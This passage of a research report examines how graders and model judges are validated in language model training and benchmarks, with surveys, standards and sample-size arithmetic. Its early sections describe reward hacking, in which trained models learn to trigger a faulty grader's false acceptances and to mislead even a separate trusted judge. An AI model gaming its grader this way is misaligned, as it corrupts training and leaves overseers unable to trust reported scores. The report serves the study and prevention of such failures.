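These reversals were random, so the model had no pattern to learn. When Plesner and colleagues used a real judge with 4 billion parameters, the model's score peaked at 70.4%, compared with 90.0% with actual tests. The score then fell while the judge's grades kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1%. They did only one training run with each judge.

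In practice, some false acceptances do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. The model evidently didn't learn to produce more of the wrong programs that the tests let through.

Most of this evidence comes from small models of one family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Results from Qwen may also make training look more tolerant of inaccurate rewards than it is. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but helped other model families little or made them worse. Researchers disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the benchmark. However, Egashira and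 colleagues found the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse in OLMo3-32B, which is not a Qwen model. A much more capable model might find grader weaknesses that these models did not, but the survey has no training studies at that scale.

### Checking the grader again after training

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. An easier check is to compare the training grader's scores with those from a second grader not used in training. A widening gap between the two, as in Su's run, is a warning sign.

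Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their second grader, after two people had checked its grades on 1,000 answers (kappa 0.93). GPT-4o was also the judge that failed in Su's run, but there the model had trained against it. A second grader kept out of training can still share the first grader's weaknesses. The survey includes a case in which responses trained to score well with one judge also misled a separate, trusted judge. This is less likely if the second grader is of a different kind, such as a set of tests alongside a model judge. Even then, the second grader loses some of its independence if developers use its scores to choose which version of the model to keep.

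Su has since switched to a judge with much shorter instructions and has not seen the problem again. But the new judge grades both training and evaluation, so if a model learned to exploit it, both scores would rise.

Planted answers also need to be replaced with new ones made from the trained model's own responses, because the old set lacks habits the model picked up in training. A single round may not be enough. In one study from the survey, researchers trained a judge to reject inputs it had wrongly accepted, which cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found other inputs that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

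People should also read a random sample of accepted answers at intervals during training. In Su's case, a random sample of five of the 47 accepted answers would almost certainly have included one without the reference. If only 5% of accepted answers are wrong, people need to read about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, by the rule of three.

A trusted grader that is too expensive to run at every training step can still help if developers use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step largely rescued the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using one every second step. In most cases the model still learned to trigger the faulty grader's errors, and the grader's false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100%. This made the faulty grader useless for evaluating the finished model, even when the model had learned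 the arithmetic.

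## How often graders are validated and what standards ask for

Most of the checks described so far come from researchers who were studying grading itself. Surveys of published papers give some idea of how often other researchers check a grader before relying on it, and official bodies have begun to say what a check should involve.

### The graders that benchmarks use

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. The researchers started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 specialists read those and kept 445. On a test sample of 50 articles, the screening model had an F1 of 84% against human labels. The model only excluded articles, so its errors could have removed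 relevant benchmarks but not added irrelevant ones.

| Grading method | Benchmarks that use it | Benchmarks that use nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Match with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Exact match works well when the answer is a letter, as in the multiple-choice questions that 40.0% of the benchmarks include. But 38.5% include short written answers, where exact match can reject many correct responses. These percentages don't show which grading method each benchmark used for which questions.

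Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even these may have left out grader error, because an ordinary confidence interval accounts only for random variation from sampling questions and responses.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which concern grading. They advise benchmark makers to validate any program or model that extracts answers, measure how much a required format lowers scores, and check failures for signs of scoring bias. Applying their advice to GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, they suggest letting a model answer with a mathematical expression that the grader evaluates, so that an arithmetic slip doesn't count as a reasoning failure.

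Each article had one main reviewer from the team of 29. The team reviewed a random sample of 46 articles twice, and the average kappa was 0.524. This version of kappa assumes that random guesses would be spread equally across the available options, so for a yes-or-no question, 0.524 corresponds to agreement on about 76% of articles. The survey's percentages are therefore approximate, especially for questions that required judgment.

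### How many papers check a model judge

Model judges have become much more common since those articles appeared. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 that covered common text-generation tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarisation. The share of these papers using a model judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, and 43% of the 2025 papers used human evaluation.

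In total, 254 papers reported comparing the judge with human graders. Their share depends on which papers are in the denominator.

| Group of papers | Number | Share reporting a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All text-generation papers | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers using a model judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers using both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

The paper's summary gives the first figure, as "fewer than 8%", but that figure counts all the papers, most of which used no judge. The second figure measures how often researchers validate the judges they use. In 2025, 16% of all the papers reported a comparison, or about 35% of those using a judge. Validation has therefore grown roughly in line with the use of judges, but most papers that use a judge still report no comparison.

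The extraction models also made mistakes. In a sample of 110 papers that people also read, 84% of the papers that the models classified as using a judge did use one. If that rate held for the 679 papers, and none of the misclassified papers reported a comparison, the share that reported one would rise from 37.4% to about 45%.

Even when a paper reports comparing its judge with human graders, the judge may have done poorly. People read 70 of the papers to find how closely judges and human graders agreed on each quality. Typical correlations were moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. A judge that ranks responses well overall may therefore measure a particular quality poorly.

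Humans appear to take part in grader validation more often in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, 36 of which involved at least one human expert in validating the judge.

| Human experts involved | Studies, of 49 |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

Having few experts is not necessarily a weakness, since three people can label a thousand answers. The choice of statistic is a clearer problem. The most common statistics were Cohen's kappa, used in 13 studies, and ordinary or rank correlation, used in 11. Neither gives the false acceptance and false rejection rates needed to correct a score for grader error.

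### What the standards require

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most specific official advice on model judges. The network consists of government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the US. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), *Automated Evaluation* is the network's first best practice document.

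It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The network was still citing that version in July.

Two other documents concern what evaluators should disclose. STREAM is a proposed standard for model reports, the documents that developers publish about new models (often called system cards). Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and its creators consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Canada's federal innovation department gives more general advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

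The table compares these documents with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Document | Who must follow it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Network guidance | Nobody; it advises outside evaluators | Validate judges against people, check graders for bias and calibration, and keep the judge's logs |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Nobody; NIST seeks "voluntary adoption" | Practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results |
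| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
| STREAM | Nobody; it is a proposed standard | Clearer disclosure of how developers test models and use the results |
| Canadian advice | Nobody | A clear purpose, and documented metrics, datasets and protocols |

The EU code has the most legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and following the code is one way to show compliance. The requirement in the table comes from the network's summary of the code's third appendix. Internal validity means a result is true of the test itself, so a grader that accepts many wrong answers would undermine it. External validity means the result holds outside the test.

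The network's guidance is more explicit about graders. Evaluators should make sure that "judge outputs are validated against human judgements on a representative sample", and the same applies to models that search transcripts for cheating. It also suggests using several judges or prediction-powered inference, and advises evaluators to consider whether a rule-based grader would be enough. The guidance doesn't set a sample size, a minimum level of agreement or qualifications for the human graders, so an evaluator could follow it with a small sample and a weak judge.

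The network recommends using the same criteria and graders for every model, so that a comparison reflects the outputs rather than differences in how they are judged. This is necessary but not sufficient, so the advice could mislead evaluators. Fiedler's judge, for example, graded one model's correct biology answers much more harshly than the other's. A representative sample therefore needs enough answers from each model to reveal such a difference.

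The network's guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for detailed advice on agents. The first exclusion leaves out safety evaluations, which also need reliable graders. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and the company uses the results to help decide whether a model is ready for release.

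### What a reader needs to know about the grader

Readers of a published score need to know which grader produced it, how often that grader was wrong, and who supplied the labels used to check it. Without the grader's name, they can't tell whether two scores are comparable, a problem *MeditronFO* encountered on HealthBench.

*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with norms of research integrity, is an example of useful disclosure. It names both judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports how many of their verdicts a program could read. GPT-5.5 returned a valid verdict on 99.5% of the 21,600 responses and Claude on 95.5%, leaving 979 responses without a valid verdict from Claude. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five ways of phrasing the requests.

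| Judge | Responses compared | Agreement with the human majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 997 | 90.8% | 0.857 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 973 | 91.5% | 0.868 |

The paper also reports that agreement was lowest on covert requests, both among people and between people and judges. Scores for these requests are therefore the least certain, which readers could not have learned from the overall figures.

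Developers may disclose more in private than they publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with STREAM and notes that several developers already give many details to selected outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. It argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. A private review can catch a faulty grader before release, but other researchers can't correct the published score without the grader's error rates.

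### Whether checking costs too much

The case against more extensive validation is that it takes money and time. RAND estimates that even non-expert graders cost over a thousand times as much as a model. At the pace of RAND's assistants, one person would take about 32 hours to grade 300 essays, and having two people grade each essay would double the total. In *GDPval*, 300 expert comparisons would take more than 300 hours. Developers also sometimes test models under tight deadlines before a release. The network acknowledges that some evaluators lack the resources for every recommended step, and says that which steps they should prioritize is an open question.

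The number of labels needed to validate a grader depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the size of the benchmark. The human sample in *SciIntBench* covers less than 5% of the responses, but it is enough to estimate GPT-5.5's agreement with people to within about 1.8 percentage points. A sample of 300 would have given a margin of about 3.3 points. Checking 300 short answers at two minutes each takes ten hours.

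A few hundred labels are often enough to find a serious problem, but the earlier calculations showed that they may not be enough to correct a score or compare several models.

Evaluators can reduce the human labelling needed to validate a model judge by having it grade fewer items. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tests how accurately AI systems fill in the fields of bibliography entries. A program graded 94.1% of the fields by comparing text, and a model judge graded the rest. One person then relabelled 521 of the fields the judge had graded, using three categories.

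The person and the judge agreed on 419 of these, or 80%, according to the published counts. The judge was generally stricter. For example, it was harsher when an entry gave the identifier of a paper's preprint instead of that of the published version, while the person treated the two as versions of the same work.

The paper reports that replacing the judge's labels with the person's changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. This is weak evidence that the judge was accurate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel and the sample was only about 1% of all the fields. A second check, which scored the models only on the fields the program had settled, is more convincing. It ranked them in the same order, so the ranking did not depend on the judge.

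How much checking is worthwhile also depends on what the score is for. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels needed when model ratings supplement them. It describes replacing people with a judge as reasonable when the quality being measured is well defined and mistakes have limited consequences. For safety and mental health, it keeps expert ratings as the standard. Even an evaluator with no budget for experts can run the auditors' cheap checks, such as submitting an empty response.

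### Checks that surveys miss

Surveys can count only the checks that papers report, so they may underestimate how often researchers validate their judges. In Yang and colleagues' survey, 179 papers used both a judge and human graders but reported no comparison between them. Of these papers, 76.3% had applied both to at least one of the same qualities. Those researchers could probably have compared the results, and some may have done so without reporting it. If all of them had, the share of judge users who validated their judge would be about 58% instead of 37%.

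The extraction method could also have missed some reported checks. Converting the papers to plain text lost much of their tables' content, and human readers found about 14 comparison figures per paper, while the model found about four. The model was more reliable at the simpler task of deciding whether a paper contained any comparison, agreeing with people on 88.9% of 90 papers.

Some researchers use a judge that another team has validated. Yang and colleagues accept this in their checklist when a public test covers the quality being measured, but a paper that relies on such a test could count as unvalidated in their survey. Relying on earlier validation is a reasonable way to choose a judge, although its error rates may differ on new models.

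A survey of papers that use model judges also leaves out researchers who decided against using one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined 49 candidate papers and kept the 33 that used a model to assess text. In two of the excluded papers, researchers had deliberately avoided model judges, in one case because judges may favour their own output and in the other because they are unreliable in languages with little training data. If researchers tend to drop judges that perform badly in a private test, published agreement figures will make judges look more reliable than they are.
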